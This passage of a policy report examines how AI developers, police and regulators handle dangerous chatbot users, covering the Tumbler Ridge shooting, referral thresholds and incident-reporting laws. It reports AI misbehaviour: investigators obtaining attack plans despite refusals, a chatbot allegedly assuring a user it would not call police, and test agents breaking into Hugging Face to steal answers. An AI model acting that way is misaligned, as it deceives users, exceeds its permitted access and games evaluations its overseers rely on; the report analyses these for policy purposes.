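| No threat | A natural source is highly likely | Continue to manage the outbreak | Nothing further |
| Possible threat | Investigators have found no likely source, or the pathogen is unusual for the area | Search for the source and share relevant findings | Search intelligence databases and share relevant results |
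| Likely threat | A positive test with no natural explanation, or intelligence that points to a crime | Join a joint investigation | Join it, open a criminal case and set up an operations centre if necessary |

The instructions are clear for the two extremes but vague for a possible threat. The main text allows separate or joint investigations at this stage, while in the sample procedure each side does its own work and shares information "where applicable". Many difficult cases will begin as possible threats, so local officials have to decide for themselves how closely to work together when they know least.

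The FBI also runs its own threat credibility evaluation whenever it suspects an intentional use of a biological agent. Headquarters convenes a call and may consult CDC or other specialists. The evaluators ask whether the method would work, whether someone could carry it out in practice and whether this particular person would do it. They compare the answers with available intelligence. These questions would suit an AI case well, because a user may have obtained a workable method from a model with no intention of using it, or may be determined to kill with a method that would fail.

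Local health officials contribute to the joint assessment, but the FBI leads the credibility evaluation. The handbook has no procedure for a health department that still suspects an attack after the FBI has decided otherwise. Paramedics and police in Amesbury had a similar disagreement.

### Investigating together

The FBI and CDC list four criteria for opening a joint investigation: a patient has tested positive for a select agent (one of the pathogens and toxins that the US government controls most strictly), there is no known natural source, the patient has no known risk factor for the disease, or FBI intelligence suggests a crime. The agencies join the criteria with "and/or", so read literally, any one is enough. That would be a low bar, because people sometimes catch plague and other select agents from animals. The criteria make more sense in combination, where a positive test raises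 suspicion and the lack of a natural explanation strengthens it.

Health officials then give the police the names and birth dates of confirmed, probable and exposed patients, the likely times and places of exposure, the strain of the pathogen and their theories about the source. They also report unusual findings, such as a theft of antibiotics or a home laboratory, and say when they plan to interview patients. The police tell health officials about planned searches and interviews, groups that may be targets, related cases, signs of preparation such as break-ins, and anything they have learned about how the attacker spread the pathogen.

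Each side decides what the other would find useful. The FBI and CDC tell police to share "relevant" information that would help health officials limit the outbreak, so detectives still have to judge what is relevant, as British police did with the Salisbury suspects' routes. The lists make a bad judgement less likely, because a detective who has read them at least knows that health officials want to hear about places the suspects may have contaminated.

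Much of the early work consists of interviewing patients. Health officers and detectives may do this together, since two separate interviews tire the patient and can produce conflicting statements that damage a prosecution. A joint interview runs roughly as follows:

1. The team meets nearby and agrees on its questions. The police run a background check on the patient and share anything relevant.
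2. A health officer approaches the hospital's managers and then the patient's doctor, who can advise on how cooperative the patient is likely to be.
3. The health officer introduces the detective and explains that they want to find out whether the patient is the victim of a crime.
4. The health officer asks questions first, usually from a standard questionnaire. The detective follows with questions about threats, strange devices, unusual parcels and acquaintances who work in laboratories.
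5. Afterwards the two compare notes and resolve discrepancies. Before handing over medical records, the health officer checks the privacy rules and should remove details that have no bearing on the crime.

The interviewers should sit instead of standing over the bed. If the patient refuses to talk to the police, the detective leaves and the health officer continues alone. Patients should also have a chance to privately tell the health officer about sensitive matters such as illegal drug use.

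The introduction in step 3 is only partly candid. The FBI and CDC acknowledge that a patient may turn out to be the attacker or someone close to the attacker, and that detectives may ask questions to test whether the patient is telling the truth. The sample wording covers only the possibility that the patient is a victim. There is a good investigative reason for this omission, but a patient who later learned of the other purpose might feel deceived, and the health department would bear some of the blame.

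### Trust, leaks and privacy law

Patients may stop talking if they expect the police to learn what they say, which would make the next outbreak harder to trace. The FBI and CDC therefore recommend that police not pursue petty crimes that come up in an interview. This protection is weak, because the agencies also accept that police may want to prosecute some of those crimes later. If a background check turns up an arrest warrant, police may open a separate investigation after consulting health officials.

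Police worry that if information leaks, a suspect may work out who informed on them, destroy evidence or escape. To limit this risk, each side marks what it hands over as "Public Health Sensitive" or "Law Enforcement Sensitive", and the recipient may not pass it on without the originating agency's approval. However, if a patient has a history of violence, the police must tell health officials at once for the officials' safety.

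Health officials also fear breaking the law. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts what health care providers, health plans and the clearinghouses that process their data may disclose about patients. Its implementing rule, *45 CFR § 164.512*, allows disclosure without the patient's permission in certain situations, including a "serious and imminent" threat to a person or the public. The provider must believe in good faith that disclosure is necessary to prevent or lessen the threat, and must disclose to someone reasonably able to do so. The disclosure must also comply with other applicable law and ethical standards.

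The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rule, interprets the exception generously. Its civil rights office says in *What constitutes a "serious and imminent" threat* that it will not second-guess a health professional's good-faith belief that a patient poses such a threat. Elsewhere HHS confirms that the exception covers even psychotherapy notes and that, depending on the circumstances, providers may warn the police, relatives or the intended target. The exception does not require them to warn anyone.

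The exception is less useful once the danger has passed. A detective who wants records only to prove who carried out a finished attack may need another route, such as a court order or a grand jury subpoena. A pending final rule might also change the standard, according to *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), a July note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, so it is worth checking the current text before relying on the exception.

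HIPAA does not ordinarily apply to companies that make general-purpose chatbots, because they are neither health care providers nor insurers. The exception could still serve as a model for AI law because it lets a private party warn someone who can act, and it protects good-faith judgements even if the danger turns out not to be real.

### How much evidence there is

The FBI and CDC claim that joint work leads to earlier detection, faster treatment and a better chance of conviction, but their handbook gives no figures to support this. It contains no count of joint investigations, no comparison with separate ones and no results from exercises. The agencies used experience since the previous edition to revise it, but did not describe the incidents behind the changes.

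The figures on training measure only how much took place. By September 2004, trainers had given an earlier course called Forensic Epidemiology 165 times in 42 states or territories. *Suspicious Biological Outbreaks*, from the National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO), advertised six joint workshops between November 2015 and August 2016, in cities from Chicago to Anchorage. Testing participants' knowledge before and after the training would be more informative. Comparing real attacks would be better still, but deliberate outbreaks are so rare that there would be very few to compare.

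Other agencies have adopted the model. The FBI and CDC's *Joint Criminal and Epidemiological Investigations Handbook* (2016) adapts it for other countries. The FBI's *Animal-Plant Health Joint Criminal-Epidemiological Investigations Course* applies it to attacks on farming, under a memorandum of understanding with the US Department of Agriculture. Livestock and crop producers attend the two-day course alongside police and veterinarians. This version is closer to the AI case because it includes private businesses with their own commercial interests. The model's widespread adoption suggests that officials find it sensible, though they could also have copied it because they had no alternative.

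The best independent support for the joint investigation model comes from failures that preceded it. GAO found that signed agreements eased coordination during the anthrax attacks, which directly supports the model's use of them. The rest of the model is a reasonable response to known mistakes, but nobody has shown that it prevents them.

### An AI version of the six elements

The FBI and CDC did not write their model for AI incidents. This report adapts it to them below, and neither agency has endorsed the adaptation.

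| Element | AI counterpart | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | Named contacts, reachable at any hour, at the developer, the police and the safety institute | A developer has users in many countries and cannot know every police force |
| Information sharing | Agreed triggers, such as a user who names a target and asks for a workable method, or a detective who finds a model's instructions on a suspect's phone | Fiction, jokes and research would set off many false alarms |
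| Joint threat assessment | A short call that classes the event as no threat, a possible threat or a likely threat | The developer may have a commercial or legal interest in the answer |
| Joint investigation | Police investigate the user while the developer and the safety institute look for the failed safeguard and for other users who got past it | The developer may itself become a defendant |
| Written agreements | An MOU on contacts, triggers, confidentiality and who approves the release of information | An MOU cannot override privacy law or a court order |
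| Training | Joint exercises with invented chat logs | Real logs are private, so realistic practice material is scarce |

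## Deciding when a developer should contact the police

Health departments and the FBI agreed on triggers for calling each other because waiting for proof had delayed them. An AI developer must also decide when to call the police about a user who seems to be planning violence, but it has far more conversations to judge and no agreed list of triggers. Each company writes its own rule for referrals. OpenAI's rule became notorious because the company applied it to a ChatGPT user in British Columbia in June 2025 and decided not to call the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

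### From flag to phone call

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company gets from an alarming conversation to a call:

1. Software scans conversations and account behaviour for signs that a user is breaking the rules. It includes classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists and tools that recognise known files.
2. Trained staff read what the software has flagged, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review or find that the user broke the rules.
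3. If the breach deserves a ban, OpenAI tries to cut off access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts, and it tries to stop new ones. The user can appeal.
4. A small number of cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against set criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

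No person reviews a conversation that the software misses, so the software's sensitivity limits every later step. The model's refusals are a separate safeguard, but Dille (2026) reports in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that GAO investigators got detailed attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite this safeguard.

It also matters whether a developer bans a user before or after contacting the police. OpenAI tries to ban users immediately, but a deeper investigation takes time, so a user may learn that the company has noticed something before anyone has decided whether to tell the police. A ban also stops the company from seeing what the user does next, and although it protects the service, it does little to protect the people the user might attack.

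Reviewers can also be too lenient. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (April 2026) covers a lawsuit in which the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI's system flagged a user for "Mass Casualty Weapons", that a human reviewer then restored the account, and that police later arrested the user. OpenAI said that it was reviewing the claim and had suspended the relevant accounts.

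OpenAI's public wording on police referrals has become firmer. In August 2025, it wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it "may" refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, it said that it does notify the police. The 2025 policy excluded users who were a danger only to themselves, because ChatGPT conversations are so private. That distinction is hard to apply to mass shooters, many of whom expect to die in the attack.

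### What OpenAI has acknowledged about Tumbler Ridge

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the company's decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, on 26 February. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected the future shooter's account, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer her, because the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning". *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (The Associated Press, 2026) also reports the company's statement that it considered alerting the police.

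On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old shooter killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an education assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had been using a second ChatGPT account. The company's system for detecting banned users who return had missed her. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI gave the second account to the police as soon as the company found it.

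O'Leary also disclosed that OpenAI had changed its referral criteria "several months" earlier. Under the 2025 test, reviewers looked for planning that was both credible and imminent. Under the new criteria, they can refer a user to police even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a date, as long as other signs suggest that violence may be close. She said that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

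If the change came several months before the letter, it came before the shooting. OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked for the date (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). If the company had rechecked its earlier bans for violence against the new criteria, by its own account it would have called the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) while the shooter was still alive. O'Leary mentioned no such review. Such a review would be a useful precaution for any developer that loosens its rule for contacting the police. It would take fairly little work, because few accounts are banned for violence compared with the whole user base, but it depends on the company still having the records.

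In the letter OpenAI promised to:

- keep revising its criteria with the Canadian government and outside experts, and be open about its reports to the police
- set up direct contacts with Canadian police
- improve its detection of banned users who return
- periodically check the thresholds of its automated systems
- point users in distress towards help in their own area

The direct contacts would provide one of the things that the FBI and CDC think agencies need before an incident. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

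### What the lawsuits allege

Much of the rest comes from people suing OpenAI. Families of seven victims filed suits in California in April, claiming that a safety team had urged management to notify the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). Students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed thirty more complaints on 2 September, and British Columbia announced its own suit on 21 September. No court has yet ruled on whether the allegations are true.

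The main dispute is over who made the June 2025 decision and why. According to the September complaints, OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended calling the RCMP. The plaintiffs say the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled them, and that Altman ratified the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the reply of Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part, said the investigators report to Kwon himself, and denied that public relations had played any role. In the quoted remarks, he did not address whether the investigators had recommended a call.

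The evidence for a disagreement inside OpenAI is fairly strong. The company admits that it considered a referral, and Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* describes some employees urging it to alert Canadian police. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), British Columbia's complaint gives a similar account, based on *Wall Street Journal* reporting and whistleblowers. The evidence that executives were protecting the company's image is much weaker. The complaint that Bond quotes makes that claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff thinks is true but cannot yet prove.

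British Columbia accuses OpenAI of negligence. It is seeking recovery costs, including the cost of a new school, and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province's lawyers wrote (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said OpenAI had refused to give the government the shooter's conversations. OpenAI has asked a California court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims, arguing that a court in British Columbia should hear them.

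On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the conversations in the court filings unsealed. In spring 2025, according to the complaints, the shooter told ChatGPT that she enjoyed thinking about carrying out a mass casualty attack. She said she had access to firearms, and she discussed attacking a shopping mall in Edmonton and a high-rise in Calgary. Johnson (2026), in *‘Barbie with a body count’*, reports that at one point the chatbot allegedly told her, "I’m not calling the cops." If so, it gave her a false sense of secrecy, because OpenAI's staff could read the conversation and call the police themselves.

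It matters which of these messages came before the ban. If reviewers in June 2025 could see a named target, access to guns and a stated intention, their finding of no credible planning is hard to defend even under the old test. If she wrote the worst messages on the second account, the more serious failure was letting her return unnoticed. Johnson describes an exchange from six months before the shooting about whether people would idolise her, so she was still using the chatbot after the ban.

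Nobody can say what a call would have achieved. She reportedly discussed places hundreds of kilometres from the school, so the RCMP would have learned of a dangerous person but not of the place she eventually attacked. Officers could have visited her and asked about the guns in the house. Whether they would have found grounds to remove them depends on facts that the authorities were still investigating when Giansante wrote in May. The province's claim that a call "could" have prevented the deaths is reasonable, but it would be much harder to prove that a call would have done so.

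### Two referrals that led to arrests

In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her in her gym's car park and said he had bought three guns. He was also harassing her with calls and texts, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to Florida investigators, who arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, two of them with an electronic monitor, according to 박 (2026) in iNews24's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. His lawyer said he had not owned any guns.

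By late June, police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo had arrested a father who told ChatGPT he meant to kill his eight-year-old son to avoid paying child support. OpenAI had passed the conversations to the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice, according to Correio Braziliense's *IA leva homem à prisão por tramar assassinato* (2026). The father was released after 54 days in custody because the investigation had taken too long, Demirel reported in September in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi* (2026).

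The referrals may have saved two lives, but they are weak evidence about where to set the threshold. Both men had named a particular victim, and the Florida man had also given a place, a method and a deadline, so he would probably have met even the strict 2025 test. The Tumbler Ridge shooter's case was harder. There is also a selection effect, because arrests make the news more often than mistaken referrals, such as a police visit to somebody who was writing a thriller. The Brazilian case also shows that a company can be right to refer someone and the case can still falter once it reaches the police and the courts.

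### What the law allows

No general US law requires a chatbot company to report a user who threatens violence. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 prohibits companies that carry or store the public's electronic messages from disclosing the contents, with exceptions listed in 18 U.S.C. § 2702. One exception lets a provider give the contents to a government body if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A parallel exception covers account records, such as the user's name.

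The Act says that a company "may" contact the police, so a company acts lawfully if it calls in good faith and does not violate the Act if it stays silent. Police must use legal process to obtain records that the company has not volunteered, which the later section on evidence covers.

The emergency exception helps to explain why companies use the word "imminent" in their own rules. If the Act covers chatbots, a company that reports a vague and distant threat may be breaking the law. The health privacy rule that lets doctors warn of a "serious and imminent" threat creates a similar incentive. Both rules were designed for cases where somebody is about to be hurt, and they give little guidance on a person who has talked about violence for weeks without naming a date.

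Courts have not settled whether the Act covers chatbots. OpenAI cited the Act when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations sealed, and Judge Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. That was a ruling on one motion, and another court could decide differently after fuller argument. If the Act does not apply, developers have much more freedom to call the police early, subject to their own privacy promises and other laws.

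The Act also complicates reports to foreign police. Its definition of a government body covers only American ones, so the emergency exception does not clearly allow a US company to send a user's messages directly to a foreign police force. The company can avoid this problem by sending them to the FBI, which then contacts its foreign counterpart, as happened in the Brazilian case. This adds a step when time is short, but the direct contacts that OpenAI promised Canada will need a legal basis.

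Canada's federal privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, likewise permits disclosure without requiring it. A company may share information with someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security, but it must promptly tell the user in writing. It may also give information to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit. This second route requires neither an emergency nor written notice to the user. As written, Canadian law therefore gave OpenAI broader permission to contact the police in June 2025 than US law did.

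### Why most alarms are false

Very few users are planning to kill anyone, so even an accurate system will be wrong about most of the users it flags. The following example illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose that 500 million people use a chatbot in a year, and that 500 of them, one in a million, are seriously planning an attack and reveal it in their conversations. The software flags 90% of those 500 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That produces 450 correct flags and about 500,000 false ones, so roughly one flag in 1,100 is a real threat. At fifteen minutes each, the flags would take about 125,000 hours to read, which is about a year's work for 70 people.

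Human reviewers then decide whom to refer to the police. Under a strict rule, they refer 50% of the real threats that reach them and 0.1% of the mistaken flags. Under a loose rule, they refer 80% of the real threats and 1% of the mistaken flags.

| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats referred to the police | 225 | 360 |
| Real threats missed | 275 | 140 |
| Other people referred to the police | 500 | 5,000 |
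| Share of referrals that are real threats | 31% | 7% |

The last row follows from a general formula. If p is the share of users who are real threats, s the chance that the whole process refers a real threat, and f the chance that it refers anyone else, then:

share of referrals that are real = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Under the loose rule, s is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and f is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. With p at one in a million, the result is about 7%. If 50 users were real threats instead of 500, the result would fall to 0.7%, even though the software and reviewers were just as accurate. Nobody knows the true value of p, which is one reason to distrust confident claims about the right threshold.

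Compared with the strict rule, the loose rule catches 135 more people who are planning attacks. It also sends the police after 4,500 more people who are not, or about 33 for each additional real threat.

The privacy objection mainly concerns those 33 people. Some would be novelists or teenagers showing off, and others would be ill. Armed officers arriving at the home of a person in a mental health crisis can themselves cause a death. Some people will stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect it to lead to the police, and they may have nobody else to talk to. A developer with users worldwide also has to consider which police force it would be calling, because some governments treat criticism as a threat. Al-Sibai described in Futurism the furious reaction to OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that it might report users.

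The public safety argument is stronger than the table makes it look. Police can check things that a developer cannot, such as earlier complaints or registered guns, and can drop many of the 5,000 without visiting anyone. People who are not planning an attack can also still do harm. The Florida man had no guns, according to his lawyer, and might never have carried out his plan, but he was frightening a real woman and pleaded guilty to a crime. Some of the people in the false-alarm row would be like him.

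Whether a chance to stop one killing justifies 33 unnecessary referrals therefore depends largely on what the police do with them. Many people would accept the loose rule if a referral led to a records check and perhaps a quiet conversation, but far fewer would if it led to a raid. The developer sets the threshold and the police decide the response, so it makes little sense for either to do so without consulting the other. The FBI and CDC procedure has a middle category, the "possible threat", for uncertain cases. In June 2025 OpenAI seems to have had no equivalent and chose between referring the user and telling the police nothing. A developer could create a middle option by asking a police liaison officer about a case without naming the user, and naming the user only if the answer made the danger look real.

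### The clearing house for child abuse reports

The United States already has a mass reporting system for online child sexual abuse. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, has run a tip line for it since 1998. Federal law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they know about it, and providers that knowingly fail to do so face fines. NCMEC adds what information it can and passes each report to a suitable police force, often abroad.

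Several features of this reporting system would also suit threats of violence. A company reports to one place, so it does not need to find the right police station in another country. The law determines whether the company must report, so executives cannot weigh the embarrassment of doing so. The Stored Communications Act expressly permits these reports, whereas a company may be unsure whether it can legally call the police about a violent user.

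The volume of reports has been a serious problem. NCMEC received 36.2 million in 2023 and marked about 64,000 of them, roughly one in 570, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. The total fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because companies began to bundle related reports together. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory concluded in 2024 that police were overwhelmed, that many reports contained too little information to act on, and that officers struggled to identify the ones that would lead them to a child in danger. A company can be fined for failing to report but not for sending a useless report, so its safest course is to send everything.

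A clearing house for threats of violence would be harder to run than one for abusive images. Abusive images are illegal in themselves, and software can often recognise copies of those investigators have already seen. Violent talk is usually legal, and its meaning depends on who is speaking and why. A much higher share of reports would therefore be false alarms, and staff would have to read private conversations to identify them.

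The law behind NCMEC's tip line also does not require companies to look for abuse material. If it did, courts might treat the companies as acting for the government, and the constitutional limits on searches would then apply. A US duty to report threats would probably have to leave scanning optional too, which would give developers an incentive to scan fewer conversations so that they had less to report. Legislators could reduce that incentive by requiring companies to publish how they monitor for violence, so that the public could at least see if a company stopped monitoring.

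### Proposals for a duty to report

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called in February for a national standard with a minimum threshold for reporting. He argued that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", particularly when they face no consequences for missing them. Giansante makes a similar case, noting that banks must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, and that health professionals have reporting duties when a patient poses a serious threat. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that nobody checks the companies' safety systems except those who profit from the technology.

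Health professionals are the more useful comparison, because a therapist also has to interpret what somebody says in private. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises that a patient is a serious danger to another person must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. But a therapist knows the patient and has perhaps a few dozen others, while a developer's reviewer reads hundreds of transcripts a week from strangers. Applying the therapist's duty to the reviewer unchanged would lead to a great many referrals or lawsuits.

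Lawsuits may create a duty to contact the police even if legislators do not. If the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs win, every developer will have a strong reason to call the police whenever it is in doubt, with no rule setting the threshold for a call. A statute could do better by setting that threshold, protecting companies that make a good-faith decision either way, and naming one body to receive the reports. It should also require the police to tell the developer and the public how many referrals proved well founded. Those counts could replace invented figures like those in the table above. A duty to contact the police would be separate from the incident reports that some laws already require developers to send to regulators.

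Another proposal would have outside experts, rather than the company, decide borderline cases. According to Giansante, Solomon and Altman discussed in late February having Canadian experts assess flagged ChatGPT conversations and decide whether to notify the police. The experts would have no commercial interest in the decision and would know Canadian police forces and services. However, they would need to work at night, and another group of strangers would see private conversations. The workload looks manageable. In the invented example, about 4,600 cases a year fall between the strict and loose rules. If 2% of the users lived in Canada, a national panel would see fewer than two of those cases a week.

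Progress in Ottawa has been slow. After the shooting, Solomon said several bills touching on AI safety were being prepared, including an update to the privacy law, but he gave no date. In late May, Giansante found that no legal framework yet required AI companies to alert the authorities, and that OpenAI had not yet published a plan for keeping its promises. In September, Sharma asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code so that someone is accountable for what AI does, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

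## Reports that developers must make to regulators

Developers in the US and Canada can choose whether to tell the police about a dangerous user, but several laws require developers to report serious incidents to a regulator. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has a binding law and a voluntary code on how to comply with it. The American laws mainly target disasters with more than 50 victims, so they don't cover most of the misuse that police deal with.

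### The laws compared

The state entries below are based on the enacted texts. For California, the source is the online archive AGORA's copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). For New York and Illinois, the sources are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| Law | What counts as an incident | Who must report | To whom | By when | Maximum penalty |
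|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", which usually requires death, injury or mass harm | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same definition | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
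| Illinois SB 315 | Same definition | Same | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to health or property | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
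| EU Code of Practice | Same as the Act | Companies that signed the Code | Same as the Act | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | None of its own |

In all three states, every developer that trains a model above the computing threshold must report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face a penalty for failing to do so. Developers do not have to report misuse of models below the threshold, though California and Illinois encourage them to.

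The states also require developers to tell an appropriate authority within a shorter deadline of 24 hours when a critical safety incident is about to kill or badly injure someone.

New York's law resembles California's because Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on it. She reportedly threatened to replace the whole bill with California's text or veto it (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Legislators kept the shorter deadline and gave the new office power to write further rules. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

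The EU's Code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign must show this another way. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the Code with Chinese and American rules. The Code allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

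Federal officials have tried several times to override state AI laws. Congress rejected an early proposal to ban state regulation, and 36 state attorneys general opposed a later attempt to add a ban to the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025. Hochul signed the original RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review, and Illinois followed in July 2026. The order leaves the state laws in place for now because overriding them would generally take an act of Congress, as Zhang and colleagues explain.

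Each state law lets the state recognise a future federal reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own. Developers that follow the federal standard would then meet the state's reporting requirements. New York would still require a copy of each report, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits.

### How the definitions work

The three states define a critical safety incident in the same words. It covers four kinds of event:

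- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or bodily injury results
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

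A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The states exclude information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

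The EU's definition covers a much broader range of harm. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a single death, serious harm to a person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The hard part is deciding whether the system "led to" the harm.

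### Three test cases

Suppose a user kills eight people after long conversations with a chatbot, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. None of the three states would require the developer to report it. Eight deaths are far below the threshold, and even a shooting with 60 victims would not qualify, because helping with a shooting is not on the list of covered conduct. The phrase "loss of control" fits a model acting on its own much better than a chatbot that helps a user get around its safeguards, but a lawyer could argue that it covers both, since the laws do not define it.

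Under the EU rules, the eight deaths easily meet the harm test, so whether the developer must report depends on the chatbot's part in them. If it suggested a method or encouraged the killer, it may have led to the deaths indirectly. If the killer only confided in it, it probably did not. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies its own set of eight escalation criteria to ten real incidents, including a school shooting whose perpetrator OpenAI had allegedly flagged without alerting the authorities. The paper classed the shooting as needing no international response, on the grounds that the AI was a possible means of detection and not a cause. The court filings in the Tumbler Ridge cases may weaken that reading if they show that ChatGPT gave the shooter practical help.

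If a model gives a user expert help in growing a pathogen and police arrest the user before any release, the developer could have no duty to report it under any of these laws, even if it finds the exchange in its logs. This is the kind of misuse legislators feared, but the states require a report only if harm follows. The deception category does not apply, because it covers only models that deceive their developers. The EU definition also requires harm in nearly every case.

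A broader reporting rule would not always catch such a case. Gomez and colleagues' criteria call for immediate escalation when a model helps with a biological or chemical weapon, even if nobody is hurt. But the researchers set aside an alleged ricin plot in India because the authorities had not confirmed that the accused used AI and he already knew some toxicology. Police and developers have to cooperate to match a suspect to a user's account before any reporting rule can apply.

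### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the test's answers. This was not misuse, because no person directed it, but it is still the best test case so far for the American definition. Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the Institute for Law and AI, concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the break-in.

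Three of the four kinds of incident require physical injury or damage on an enormous scale, and the break-in caused neither. The only remaining kind was deception, which requires three elements.

This element requires that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. They bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers, which may count as deception. But they may just have been using every available means to solve the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, within days of OpenAI's disclosure, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Evidence that they had would make this element much easier to establish.

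The deception also had to happen outside a test designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think this requirement was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking on a set task in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

Finally, the incident had to demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest element to meet. OpenAI's critics have an argument that it did, because an autonomous cyberattack is on the list of dangerous conduct. But nobody was hurt, and the financial damage was limited, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. If any sign of greater hacking ability were enough, most improvements in AI models would have to be reported.

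Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer may be unable to settle such questions without the investigation that a report is supposed to start. Their objection is persuasive even if a court would eventually decide that this incident was reportable.

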